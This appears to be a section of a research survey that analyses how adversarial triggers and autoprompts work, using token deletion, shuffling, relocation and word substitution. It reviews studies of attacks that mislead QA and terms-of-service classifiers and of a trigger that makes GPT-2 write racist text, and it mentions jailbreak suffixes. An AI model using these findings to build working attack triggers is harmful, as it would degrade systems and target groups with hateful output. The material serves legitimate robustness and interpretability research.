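These procedures come from earlier work on explaining ordinary model decisions. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single words from film reviews and measured how much the probability of the correct label changed. Erasing some words helped the model. For example, it did better without the word "skip" in a positive review that advised readers to "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". Li and colleagues also trained a program to find the smallest set of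 words whose removal would change the model's decision.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they called input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Questions about a paragraph shrank to 2.3 words on average. One question, about how Tesla spent an investor's money, shrank to the single word "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers showed almost no preference between the reduced inputs and versions with words deleted at random.

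The tokens left after pruning a trigger are enough for the model, but they may not be an explanation that makes sense to a person. Feng and colleagues also found that importance scores can change abruptly from one deletion to the next. In one question, the most important word became the least important after one more deletion. Leave-one-out scores therefore describe only the full trigger, and a researcher who wants to delete a second token has to recalculate them.

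### Necessary tokens and sufficient tokens

A token is necessary if the effect disappears without it, and sufficient if it produces the effect alone. Deleting one token at a time (leave-one-out) tests for necessity, but testing for sufficiency requires running the token by itself. Both properties are usually a matter of degree, because success rates can fall without reaching zero.

The question-answering triggers of Wallace and colleagues illustrate the difference. BiDAF can only return phrases that appear in the text, so deleting the target answer from the trigger makes success impossible unless the paragraph happens to contain it already. The target answer is therefore necessary because of how the attack works, and a deletion test on it would tell us little. The control that uses the target answer alone shows whether it is also sufficient, and the results differ widely between question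 types:

| Question type | Target answer alone | Full trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 42.9% |

The surrounding words account for almost all of a trigger's success on "why" questions but only about a quarter of it on "when" questions. This is probably because any date looks like a possible answer to a "when" question, whereas a phrase needs more context to look like a reason. Wallace and colleagues also cut each question down to its question word. The triggers then succeeded on 96% of "why" questions and on every question of the other three types, so the rest of the question normally partly protects the model by helping it find the real answer.

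The last word of the GPT-2 trigger has the most obvious connection to the output, but it is not sufficient: used alone, it succeeds 2% of the time, compared with 63% for the full trigger. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Subhash and colleagues report deleting only that word, so these results do not show whether it is necessary.

### When tokens work together or back each other up

Leave-one-out can mislead. Suppose a trigger has five tokens, A to E, and a success rate of 80%, compared with zero when there is no trigger. A and B add 40 percentage points together but nothing separately. Either C or D adds another 40 points, and having both adds no more than having one. E has no effect.

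| Token | Drop when removed | Success rate alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B a combined score of 80 points, twice what the pair contributes. It gives C and D the same score as E, although deleting both C and D would halve the success rate. Running each token alone instead gives C and D a combined score of 80 points and gives A and B zero. Greedy pruning would remove E and either C or D, depending on chance, and whichever of the two remained would look indispensable.

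Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, correct both errors by averaging over subsets of the trigger. Let *N* be the set of all *n* tokens, *S* any subset that leaves out token *i*, and *s(S)* the success rate when the trigger contains only the tokens in *S*, in their original order. The value of token *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[s(S\cup\{i\})-s(S)\big]$$

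Suppose the tokens are added to an empty trigger in a random order, each in its usual place. The Shapley value of token *i* is the average rise in the success rate when *i* is added. Adding A raises the rate by 40 points if B is already there, which happens in half of all orders, so A's value is 20. Adding C raises it by 40 points if D is not there yet, which also happens in half of all orders, so C's value is also 20. The values of all the tokens add up to 80, the full effect of the trigger.

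The drawback is the number of subsets to test. A ten-token trigger has 1,024 and a 20-token trigger has over a million, so in practice researchers would have to estimate the values from a sample of random orders. Many of the subsets are also short fragments, which makes the problem of unfamiliar inputs worse than it is for a single deletion.

Shapley values also can't show why a token got its score. A and C both get 20, although A works only with B, while C can be replaced by D. Deleting pairs of tokens can distinguish these cases. Removing A and B together causes a 40-point drop, less than the 80-point sum of their separate drops, which suggests that they work as a unit. Removing C and D together also causes a 40-point drop, even though removing either one alone causes none, which suggests that either can replace the other. A ten-token trigger has only 45 pairs, so testing them all takes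 far fewer tests than trying every subset.

Li and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in classifiers trained on word vectors, which represent each word as a list of 50 numbers. One of the 50 numbers dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the classifiers, another became dominant, and performance did not suffer even after they removed both. Retraining allowed the classifiers to adjust, whereas a trigger test does not retrain the model. Still, an importance score calculated on the original classifiers would have greatly exaggerated how much they depended on the first number.

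### Deletion in universal triggers

Wallace and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test on their question-answering triggers. Deleting any one token lowered the success rate on BiDAF, the model they had built the triggers for. They don't report by how much, so the results don't show which tokens mattered most or whether some drops were tiny.

The results were different on another model. Wallace and colleagues also tried the triggers on a version of BiDAF that uses ELMo, an older method of representing words in context. They removed tokens while querying this second model, looking for the reduction that worked best on it:

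| Question type | Number of questions | Full trigger (better of two versions) | Reduced trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 49.7% | 72.9% |
| Who | 1,109 | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| When | 713 | 31.4% | 42.8% |
| Where | 478 | 30.7% | 51.3% |

The reduced "why" trigger lacks two punctuation marks and one ordinary word. Removing any of these weakened the attack on the original model, but removing all three made it much stronger on the ELMo model. Whether a token is necessary therefore depends on the model. Wallace and colleagues conclude that their triggers "overfit" the model they were built on, meaning that some tokens exploit its peculiarities.

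These figures somewhat overstate how well the reduced triggers work, because the researchers chose each reduction for its success on the ELMo model and don't report testing the chosen ones on new questions. The two-point gain on "who" questions may be due only to luck in the selection, but luck is a much less plausible explanation for "why" questions, where the reduced trigger succeeded on about 36 more of the 155.

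*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* offers some support for the idea that tokens overfit. Its fact-retrieval prompts normally came from a search on one model, but the researchers also built some with two models, one to propose tokens and the other to choose among them. The best of these pairs produced prompts that worked better across 15 models. Information was spread more evenly across the tokens in these prompts, and deleting tokens did less damage. Some other pairs produced prompts that transferred worse than those from a single model.

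Subhash and colleagues truncated the GPT-2 trigger from the left to preserve its last word, which had stood out in the model's attention weights (the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others). Racist output became less frequent with each cut, though some outputs were still problematic. The last word alone no longer worked as an attack.

That last result fits the 2% that Wallace and colleagues measured, but ten samples per version are too few to confirm it. Subhash and colleagues give no counts for the intermediate versions, so readers can't tell whether the effect faded steadily or mostly disappeared after one deletion. The result suggests that the last word doesn't produce the whole effect, but it doesn't show which of the earlier words contribute most, because they were always deleted in the same order.

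### How much of an autoprompt is dead weight

Rakotonirina and colleagues used greedy pruning on their 208 ten-token autoprompts for Pythia-6.9B. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts without changing the continuation at all, removing an average of 2.6 tokens from each of these. Averaged over all 208 prompts, about 1.9 of the ten tokens could be removed.

Rakotonirina and colleagues sorted tokens roughly into language-like ones and non-linguistic ones, such as digits, punctuation and fragments of code. Non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained. Combined with the overall pruning rate, these figures imply that about 31% of non-linguistic tokens were prunable, compared with 14% of language-like ones. Many of the tokens that make an autoprompt look strange are therefore unnecessary, but most of them still have an effect.

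A token's position mattered even more. The last token was almost never prunable, and the tokens just before it were harder to delete than earlier ones. Rakotonirina and colleagues point out that the last token often leads naturally into the continuation, as "they" would lead into a verb. To check this, they counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. Most pairs inside the autoprompts never occur there, but pairs joining an autoprompt's last token to the first token of the continuation were about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

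The natural control prompts were even easier to shorten. Greedy pruning worked on more than 99.5% of them and removed 23.8 of their 39 tokens on average, or 61%, without changing the continuation. It often removed modifiers or function words, but in many cases the remaining text was no longer grammatical. As with the autoprompts, pruning almost always kept the last token.

The natural prompts were about four times as long, so they had more room for unnecessary words, especially near the beginning. But length doesn't fully explain the deletions, because 95% of the natural prompts also lost at least one of their last ten tokens. Natural prompts therefore tolerate deletion too. If anything, the ten-token prompts found by the search had fewer unnecessary tokens than human writing of the same length.

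The amount of dead weight in autoprompts varied a good deal between models:

| Model | Autoprompts that could be shortened | Tokens removed, average over all autoprompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 60% | 1.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 86% | 2.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 27% | 0.4 |

In the Pythia family, autoprompts for larger models contained more prunable tokens, but the OLMo models showed no such trend. The outlier was OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only model trained to follow instructions. It needed nearly every token of its autoprompts, but could lose 21.4 tokens from the average natural prompt, almost as many as the other models. It may be harder to steer with nonsense, so that only autoprompts in which every token is needed produce the target output. This is only a guess, because it rests on 104 autoprompts from a single instruction-trained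 model.

### Removing tokens at random

Cherepanova and Zou tested whether their successful 20-token prompts sat in a flat minimum, where small changes do little harm. They removed, replaced or permuted randomly chosen tokens, repeated every edit with five random seeds per prompt, and averaged how often the prompts still reproduced their target text exactly.

| Edit | Prompts that stopped working |
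|---|---|
| One token removed or replaced | Over 70% |
| Two or more tokens removed or replaced | Over 90% |
| Four or more tokens permuted | Over 95% |
| All punctuation removed | 97% |

(Their introduction gives a more severe figure for removing one token, a success rate below 20%, which would mean that over 80% stopped working.)

Replacing a token did about as much damage as removing one. Removal shifts every token after it, while replacement leaves the other tokens in their original positions, so the shift is probably not the main reason removal broke prompts. Permuting tokens did slightly less damage than removing or replacing them, perhaps because it keeps all of the tokens in the prompt, but the prompts still stopped working after a little permuting.

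The punctuation result doesn't establish that punctuation has a special effect on these models, even on Llama 2, whose prompts were full of it. Cherepanova and Zou removed all of the punctuation at once, and removing just two random tokens already broke over 90% of prompts. A fair control would remove the same number of other tokens. Deleting punctuation can also change how the remaining text is tokenized.

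The result is also consistent with the finding that punctuation is relatively prunable. If about 31% of non-linguistic tokens are prunable, as in the Pythia-6.9B autoprompts, and each is prunable independently of the others, only about 3% of prompts with three such tokens would still work after all three were deleted.

### Why the two results seem to disagree

Rakotonirina and colleagues report that almost three-quarters of autoprompts can lose a token without changing the output, while Cherepanova and Zou report that removing one token breaks more than 70% of them. Most of this apparent conflict comes from how the teams chose the token. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried every token in the prompt to see whether any could be removed, whereas Cherepanova and Zou removed one at random.

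A ten-token prompt with two prunable tokens counts as a success for greedy pruning, but deleting one token at random will break it 80% of the time. The Pythia-6.9B autoprompts had an average of 1.9 prunable tokens out of ten, so a random deletion should break roughly 81% of them. This estimate is close to what Cherepanova and Zou found, but it is inexact because pruning removes tokens in sequence, and a token may become prunable only after another is removed.

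If 20% to 30% of random deletions do no harm, a 20-token prompt contains on average four to six tokens that could each be deleted harmlessly. Removing a second token raised the failure rate from over 70% to over 90%, about as expected if these tokens were spread across many prompts. If they all belonged to a few very robust prompts, a second deletion would have done little further damage. Greedy pruning would probably have shortened most of these prompts too.

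Other differences between the experiments could still matter:

- **The search.** Rakotonirina and colleagues ran their search for at most 50 steps, and Cherepanova and Zou ran theirs for 1,000. A longer search has more opportunities to replace tokens that contribute nothing.
- **The target.** Rakotonirina and colleagues used continuations that the model had written itself, with an average length of 8.4 tokens. Cherepanova and Zou used sentences from outside sources, some of them more than 22 tokens long. A longer target gives an edit more chances to change at least one word, which is enough to count as a failure.
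- **The model.** Cherepanova and Zou tested only chat models. In the other study, the one instruction-trained model had the fewest prunable tokens by far.

The remaining evidence is broadly consistent with most tokens contributing to a trigger's effect and a few being unnecessary. Ishibashi and colleagues found that random deletions reduced accuracy for both their autoprompts and hand-written prompts. For jailbreak suffixes, *Mask-GCG* reports that most tokens contribute to the attack and a small minority are redundant.

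## Shuffling and moving a trigger: does order or position matter

Deletion tests show which tokens a trigger needs, but not whether their order matters. Shuffling the tokens tests that, and moving the trigger tests whether its position matters.

### Three things position can mean

A trigger's effect could depend on the order of its tokens, on which token comes last, or on where the whole trigger sits in the input. For example, a trigger might need a certain word at the end but work with the others in any order. Different tests separate these possibilities:

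| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | The order of all the tokens | The set of tokens |
| Shuffle with the last token fixed | The order of the other tokens | The set of tokens and the last token |
| Word-level shuffle | The order of the words | The order of the tokens inside each word |
| Placement test | The text on either side of the trigger | The trigger itself |

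A researcher can try all 24 orders of a four-word trigger, but ten tokens have over 3.6 million orders, so researchers try a random sample. Most of the studies below use ten shuffles per prompt. A random shuffle leaves one token in its original position on average, and the last of ten tokens stays last in a tenth of all shuffles. If a trigger repeats a token, some shuffles change very little. It therefore helps to record how far each shuffled version is from the original. Ishibashi and colleagues did this with edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. For all four of their autoprompts, accuracy fell as the distance grew.

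To test whether the last token's position matters, the researcher compares a full shuffle with one that leaves the last token in place. But keeping any token in place could preserve some of the trigger's effect, because one fewer token moves. A fair comparison is between a shuffle that fixes the last token and one that fixes a randomly chosen earlier token, so that the same number of tokens move in both.

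A token-level shuffle can separate the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split, while a word-level shuffle keeps them together. But a word-level shuffle can still change the tokens themselves. GPT-2's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token, so a word moved to the start of the text usually becomes a different token.

In models that generate text from left to right, moving a trigger from the end of the prompt to the front also changes the prompt's last token, the one directly before the output. After the move, the user's text comes between the trigger and the output. A researcher can separate the effect of the trigger's position from the effect of the last token by ending every version of the prompt with the same neutral phrase.

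### The last word of the GPT-2 trigger

Subhash and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the four words in the GPT-2 trigger, and only 6 produced coherent racist text. In 5 of those 6, the last word was the one that names a racial group. In one order where this word came second to last, the model wrote a cheerful sentence about the reader's family.

To judge this result, we need to know how many orders put that word last in the first place. With one word fixed at the end, the other three can appear in only 6 ways, and 5 of these worked:

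| Position of the word | Orders that worked | Orders that failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Anywhere else | 1 | 17 | 6% |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven if the word's position made no difference. There are 134,596 ways to choose 6 successful orders out of 24. In 108 of them, exactly 5 of the 6 have the word last, and in one of them all 6 do:

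$$p=\frac{\binom{6}{5}\binom{18}{1}+\binom{6}{6}\binom{18}{0}}{\binom{24}{6}}=\frac{108+1}{134{,}596}\approx 0.0008$$

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Subhash and colleagues had already singled out this word because of its attention weights, so they weren't picking the most striking pattern afterwards. Even if they could have picked any of the four words, multiplying the probability by four gives only about 0.003.

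The 24 orders include the original, which a search had selected because it worked. If it was one of the six successes and we leave it out, the rates become 4 of 5 and 1 of 18, and *p* rises to about 0.003. The pattern survives this correction, but the test has other weaknesses. Subhash and colleagues don't report how many texts they read for each order. In the original experiment on GPT-2, 37 of 100 texts from the unedited trigger contained no explicit racism. If they read one text per order, an order that worked as well as the unedited trigger could easily have counted as a failure. Some orders also contained different tokens from the original, and the result comes from only one trigger.

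When that word came last, the order of the other three hardly seemed to matter. At least some of them were still necessary, because the last word alone rarely led to racist text. The first three words of this trigger may therefore act as a bag of keywords, followed by a word that has to come last.

There are at least two possible reasons why the plural noun has to come last. The model might give extra weight to the last token, whatever it is. Or the reason might be grammatical, because a plural noun at the end of the prompt is a natural subject for the next sentence, so the text that follows is likely to be about the group it names.

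It's also unclear whether the word has to be last in the trigger or last in the whole prompt. Wallace and colleagues measured the 63% success rate with the trigger as GPT-2's entire input, so the last word of the trigger was also the last word of the prompt. They also show offensive outputs from prompts in which a user's words follow the trigger, but they don't report how often such prompts produce them. Repeating the 24 orders with neutral text after the trigger would help answer the question.

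### Is the last token special in other prompts?

Rakotonirina and colleagues expected to find the same pattern in autoprompts, with a last token that couldn't move and earlier tokens that could. They pruned each autoprompt, then shuffled it ten times with all tokens free to move and ten times with the last one fixed. They did the same with the natural prompts and compared the continuations with the originals by BLEU score:

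| Model | Autoprompts, all tokens shuffled | Autoprompts, last token fixed | Natural prompts, all tokens shuffled | Natural prompts, last token fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

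Keeping the last token in place helped in every model, and for autoprompts the difference was statistically significant each time. It remained significant when the comparison condition kept a random earlier token in place, so the last token has a special role. But even the highest score in the table is less than half of the 0.2 they treat as a moderate effect. The order of the earlier tokens also matters, contrary to what they expected.

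For Pythia-6.9B with the last token fixed, the standard deviation of the BLEU scores was 0.11, almost twice the mean. BLEU can't fall below zero, so a minority of autoprompts must have kept much more of their continuation than the average autoprompt did.

Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that autoprompts contain short sequences that need to stay together, such as the pieces of a split word. They checked this on neighbouring pairs of tokens that occur in Pythia's training data in at least one order, and found that 60.5% appeared in the autoprompt in their more common order. If the order were arbitrary, the figure should be about 50%, so this is only modest support. It also excludes the majority of pairs, which never occur in the training data. Shuffling the same prompts both by token and by word would test the idea more directly.

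These results don't necessarily contradict those for the GPT-2 trigger. That trigger succeeds if the model writes any of a huge number of racist texts, whereas an autoprompt has to reproduce one particular continuation. Shuffling the earlier tokens could change the wording completely without changing the subject, and BLEU would score this as a near-total failure. Another difference is that Subhash and colleagues kept their words intact.

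In models that fill in a blank, the last token of a trigger isn't always next to the output. In the five-token prompts of *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, the blank comes right after the last token, and deleting that token reduced the accuracy of BERT's prompts far more than deleting any other. BERT uses the text on both sides of a blank and doesn't process it from left to right, so the token's importance may come from being next to the output. But tokens next to the output aren't always more important. Ishibashi and colleagues used a template in which the blank comes before the ten trigger tokens. In one of their two datasets, deleting the token next to the blank reduced accuracy from 68.3% to 62.1%, and deleting the last token reduced it to 62.9%. Both results are typical of the ten positions, which ranged from 59.4% to 65.6%.

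### Shuffling the question-answering triggers

Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words surrounding the target answer in their four question-answering triggers, leaving the answer intact. The table compares the results with the success rate of the answer alone. The last two columns show how much of the surrounding words' contribution remained after shuffling.

| Question type | Original order | Average of ten shuffles | Best of ten shuffles | Answer alone | Effect left, average | Effect left, best |
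|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 4% | 19% |
| Who | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.8% | 68% | 82% |
| When | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | None | 87% |
| Where | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 16.9% | 69% | 92% |

Wallace and colleagues write that shuffled triggers have a low success rate on average, but that the best shuffle comes close to the original. This doesn't fit the "why" trigger, whose best shuffle succeeded on about 10 of 155 questions, compared with 49 for the original. It also makes the "who" and "where" triggers seem more sensitive to token order than they are, since their shuffled versions kept over two-thirds of the effect on average.

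Repeated words may explain part of the difference. In the "who" and "where" triggers, three of the four tokens after the answer are the same question word. If the shuffles kept each token on its own side of the answer, those four tokens had only four distinct orders, so shuffling often changed little. The "why" and "when" triggers have no repeated tokens, and shuffling removed on average almost all of their effect, or more than all of it. With only four triggers, this could be a coincidence.

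The "why" trigger has six tokens, all in front of the answer, so there are 720 possible orders. The ten shuffles show that effective orders are not very common, but they can't rule out that some untested orders work. If a quarter of all orders were effective, a random sample of ten would still miss them all about 6% of the time.

It also suggests that the trigger needs more than one well-placed keyword. Wallace and colleagues found that "because" is the word most strongly associated with the text just before answers to "why" questions, and in this trigger it comes two places before the answer. If the shuffles kept all six tokens in front of the answer, each had a one-in-three chance of putting "because" in one of the last two places. There is then a 98% chance that at least one of the ten shuffles did so, but none of the ten succeeded on more than 6.5% of questions.

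### Are autoprompts more sensitive to order than natural prompts?

The studies broadly agree that shuffling damages autoprompts (Cherepanova and Zou's permutations also broke most of theirs), but they disagree about whether it damages natural prompts less. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that autoprompts rely more heavily on word order. They shuffled each prompt ten times on two datasets, CommitmentBank (CB) and the larger MNLI, which both ask whether one text follows from another:

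| Prompt | Dataset | Accuracy before shuffling | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoprompts | CB | 68.3% | 54.2% |
| Hand-written | CB | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Autoprompts | MNLI | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| Hand-written | MNLI | 65.5% | 59.3% |

For the autoprompts on CB, shuffling reduced accuracy about as much as deleting seven of the ten tokens at random, which lowered it to 54.8%. The hand-written prompt looks much more robust, but Ishibashi and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to use it, and apart from the texts and the blank, it consists of three punctuation marks. Deleting all three marks lowered accuracy on CB by only half a percentage point, to 94.6%, so shuffling them reveals little about the role of word order in natural language.

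On MNLI, the punctuation contributed more. Deleting it reduced accuracy by 12.9 points, to 52.6%, and shuffling it reduced accuracy by 6.2 points, about half as much. The autoprompts started at 37.7%, only about 4 points above the 33% expected from guessing among the three labels, and shuffling removed most of that margin. Ishibashi and colleagues report the loss as a proportion of the original accuracy, which gives similar figures of 10% for autoprompts and 9% for the hand-written prompt, although shuffling removed a much larger share of what the autoprompts contributed.

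Melamed and colleagues designed a test specifically to compare the two kinds of prompt. Let *ã* and *b̃* be random shuffles of prompts *a* and *b*. They define *a* as more order-sensitive than *b* if

$$P\big(d_{KL}(a\,\|\,\tilde a)>d_{KL}(b\,\|\,\tilde b)\big)>0.5$$

In words, shuffling *a* changes the model's responses to *a* more than shuffling *b* changes its responses to *b*, and this happens more than half the time. The test works as follows:

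1. Take a natural prompt and its garbled twin, and shuffle the tokens of both.
2. Estimate the KL divergence between each prompt and its shuffled version, and record which is larger.
3. Repeat with new shuffles. The natural prompt counts as the more sensitive of the pair if its divergence was larger in more than half of the trials, and a tie counts as half.
4. Do the same for all 100 pairs. The result, *U*, is the share of pairs in which the natural prompt was more sensitive.

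A *U* above 0.5 therefore means that natural prompts are usually the more order-sensitive ones. The last column gives *w*, the average share of individual trials in which the natural prompt had the larger divergence:

| Model | Starting point of the search | *U* (95% interval) | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, seven sizes | Arbitrary tokens | 1.00 (0.95 or 0.96 to 1.00) | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-4's suggestion | 0.97 (0.92 to 0.99) | 0.94 |
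| Gemma-2B | Arbitrary tokens | 0.63 (0.52 to 0.71) | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2B | GPT-4's suggestion | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.89) | 0.67 |
| Vicuna-7B | Arbitrary tokens | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) | 0.54 |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4's suggestion | 0.39 (0.29 to 0.48) | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4's suggestion | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) | 0.32 |

Natural prompts were more sensitive than garbled ones in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, but less sensitive in Mistral. Melamed and colleagues report no significant difference for Vicuna. That holds for the search that started from arbitrary tokens, but the other search's interval lies entirely below 0.5, which suggests that its garbled prompts were somewhat more sensitive. *U* can exaggerate a difference, because a pair counts fully even if its trials were almost evenly split. In Gemma with GPT-4's suggestions, the natural prompt was more sensitive in 84% of pairs but in only 67% of trials.

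Some of the apparent conflict between studies comes from how they measured the outcome. Melamed and colleagues used KL divergence on Pythia-6.9B and found that natural prompts were more sensitive to shuffling in every pair. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested the same model with BLEU, and the scores after a full shuffle point in the same direction, at 0.03 for autoprompts and 0.02 for natural prompts. Scores that close to zero show that neither kind of prompt still produces its original continuation, and they leave little room for a difference between the two. KL divergence compares how much shuffling damages each prompt but doesn't show whether either one still works.

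*U* also varies by model. Among searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion, it ranges from 0.25 for Mistral to 0.97 for Phi-2, all by the same measure. Training may be part of the reason. The two base models, Pythia and Phi-2, have the highest values, while the tested versions of Gemma, Vicuna and Mistral had been trained to follow instructions. But five model families are too few to separate the effect of training from their many other differences.

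The starting point of the search doesn't explain much. GPT-4's suggestions are ordinary English sentences, so prompts that started from them might keep more of their natural word order and be more sensitive to shuffling. With these suggestions, *U* was lower in Vicuna, which fits this idea, but higher in Gemma. The two intervals for Vicuna also overlap.

Another possible explanation is that some garbled twins had little effect on the output even before shuffling. Shuffling such a prompt can't change the output much, so the prompt will look robust to shuffling. Melamed and colleagues acknowledge that their search sometimes failed to find a close match to the natural prompt. Repeating the test on only the closest pairs would show whether these poor matches affect the results.

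A weak starting point also complicates the claim that prompts that transfer well between models depend less on order. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* reports how much of their accuracy prompts kept after shuffling, measured on the model that had proposed their tokens, and how well the unshuffled prompts worked across 15 models:

| Models used in the search | Share of accuracy kept after shuffling | Average accuracy across 15 models, unshuffled |
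|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.0% | 26.9% |
| BERT and GPT-2 | 24.5% | 27.0% |
| BERT and T5 | 27.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-2 | 32.4% | 18.9% |
| T5 and GPT-2 | 35.8% | 16.0% |
| T5 | 36.0% | 18.9% |

The claim rests on the combined BERT and T5 prompts, which transferred best and kept a larger share of their accuracy after shuffling than the prompts from BERT alone. They kept a larger share only because they started at 41.1% accuracy rather than 50.1%, and both sets fell to 11.5%. Across all six sets, the three that kept the most accuracy after shuffling were the three that transferred worst. The paper makes no causal claim and notes that the prompts from T5 alone are particularly robust to shuffling.

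### Moving the whole trigger

Wallace and colleagues built their question-answering triggers for the front of the paragraph, then moved them to the end without changing them:

| Question type | Front | End | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 37.4% | +18% |
| Who | 34.4% | 13.5% | −61% |
| When | 39.4% | 13.9% | −65% |
| Where | 42.9% | 31.6% | −26% |

Many of the triggers do still work at the end, as they conclude, but the "who" and "when" triggers lost more than half of their success. The "why" trigger improved by only nine questions out of 155, so the gain may be due to chance. It still worked after the move but almost never worked when shuffled, so it needs something close to its original order but doesn't need to be at the front. The "who" trigger, by contrast, lost more success from the move than from an average shuffle.

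Wallace and colleagues tested the target answer alone at the front of the paragraph, where it succeeded on 28.6% of "when" questions, but they didn't run the same control at the end. The full "when" trigger succeeded on only 13.9% at the end, perhaps because the model was less likely to choose any answer from there. In that case, the surrounding words might have contributed as much as before. Without the control, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the answer's new position and how much from the words around it.

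Moving a finished trigger is also an unfair way to compare positions, because the search tailored it to one of them. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, searched for a new trigger at each position instead. They attacked a model that flags unfair clauses in websites' terms of service, trying to make it accept those clauses as fair. Without a trigger, it recognized 80.1% of the unfair clauses. Lower figures in the table mean a stronger attack:

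| Trigger length | Beginning of clause | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 56.7% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| 5 tokens | 31.4% | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| 8 tokens | 12.8% | 16.9% | 19.2% |

The beginning was the most vulnerable position at every length, even when Xu and colleagues excluded word fragments from the search. The test set had only about 400 unfair clauses, so the gaps of a few points for three-token triggers could be noise. The gap of about 12 points for five-token triggers is too large to be noise. But each figure comes from a single trigger, and another run of the search might have found a better or worse one. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may attend more to the beginning of the text, but they don't test this.

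Their experiment shows where an attacker could do the most damage, but not whether a given trigger would still work if moved. A full comparison would also test every finished trigger at the other positions, as the 2026 jailbreak study *Beyond Suffixes* does for the front and end of a prompt. Developers who test a trigger only in the position where the search built it may miss positions where it works better.

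## Replacing words: does meaning matter

Deleting or moving a token also changes the trigger's length or order. A substitution test keeps both the same and changes only the token in one position, so it is the most direct way to find out whether a trigger depends on what its words mean.

### A graded series of replacements

A single replacement reveals little, because the new word differs from the old one in several ways at once. A better test uses a series of replacements that keep less and less of the original word. Suppose a trigger ends in "doctors":

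| Replacement | Example | What the trigger probably needs if the effect disappears at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | "physicians" | That exact token |
| Word from the same category | "lawyers" | That specific meaning |
| Unrelated word with the same grammar | "bricks" | A word from that category |
| Placeholder | A dummy token | A real word, perhaps with the right grammar |

If a trigger still works after a placeholder replaces one of its tokens, it needs at most some token in that position. Deleting the token can show whether the position needs to be filled at all.

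Each step requires several replacement words, because a single word can fail for reasons other than its meaning. "Physicians" might fail as a replacement for "doctors" because it is rarer, or because the tokenizer splits it into more pieces, so replacements should have the same number of tokens as the original and roughly the same frequency. The researcher should also check whether each new word produces the target behaviour without the rest of the trigger.

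A trigger word can be replaced with an unrelated one and still work. Wallace and colleagues list the five most effective one-word triggers against models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Without a trigger, one of these models correctly classified 89.5% of the sentences that did follow. Each of the five words brought this below 2%. "Nobody" and "never" are related in meaning, as are "sad" and "scared", but the fifth word is "championship", which a test that tried only synonyms of "nobody" would miss. In the training data, the trigger words tend to occur in sentences that contradict the one before, and that association seems to matter more than their meaning.

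Synonym replacement doesn't work for most tokens in a searched trigger, because a closing bracket or half a word has no synonyms. Subhash and colleagues name this as the drawback of their substitution test. The meaning of a fragment also depends on its neighbours. If a trigger contains "tele" followed by "scope", replacing "scope" with "phone" changes the whole word to "telephone". Researchers have therefore tested only the meaningful tokens, used one placeholder for every token, or tried thousands of replacements and looked for what the successful ones have in common.

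### Swapping the last word of the GPT-2 trigger

Subhash and colleagues replaced only the last word of the GPT-2 trigger, the name of a racial group. When they substituted the name of another racial or religious group, the model wrote racist text about that group. Nationalities also consistently led to offensive text, although they didn't appear in the target texts used in the search. Wallace and colleagues had already noticed that other group names worked, but neither team gives success rates.

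Subhash and colleagues then tried every word from the target texts in the last position. They found no relationship between these words and the output, and even the offensive words did not reliably produce problematic text. This is evidence against the idea that the trigger works simply by containing a word from the target text.

Of 100 random English words, 5 led to problematic output (95% interval about 2% to 11%). The five were "barrage", "pound", "dangerous", "fiery" and "atheist". "Atheist" names a kind of person and most of the others suggest violence, but it's easy to find a pattern in five words after the fact. Subhash and colleagues don't report testing these words again.

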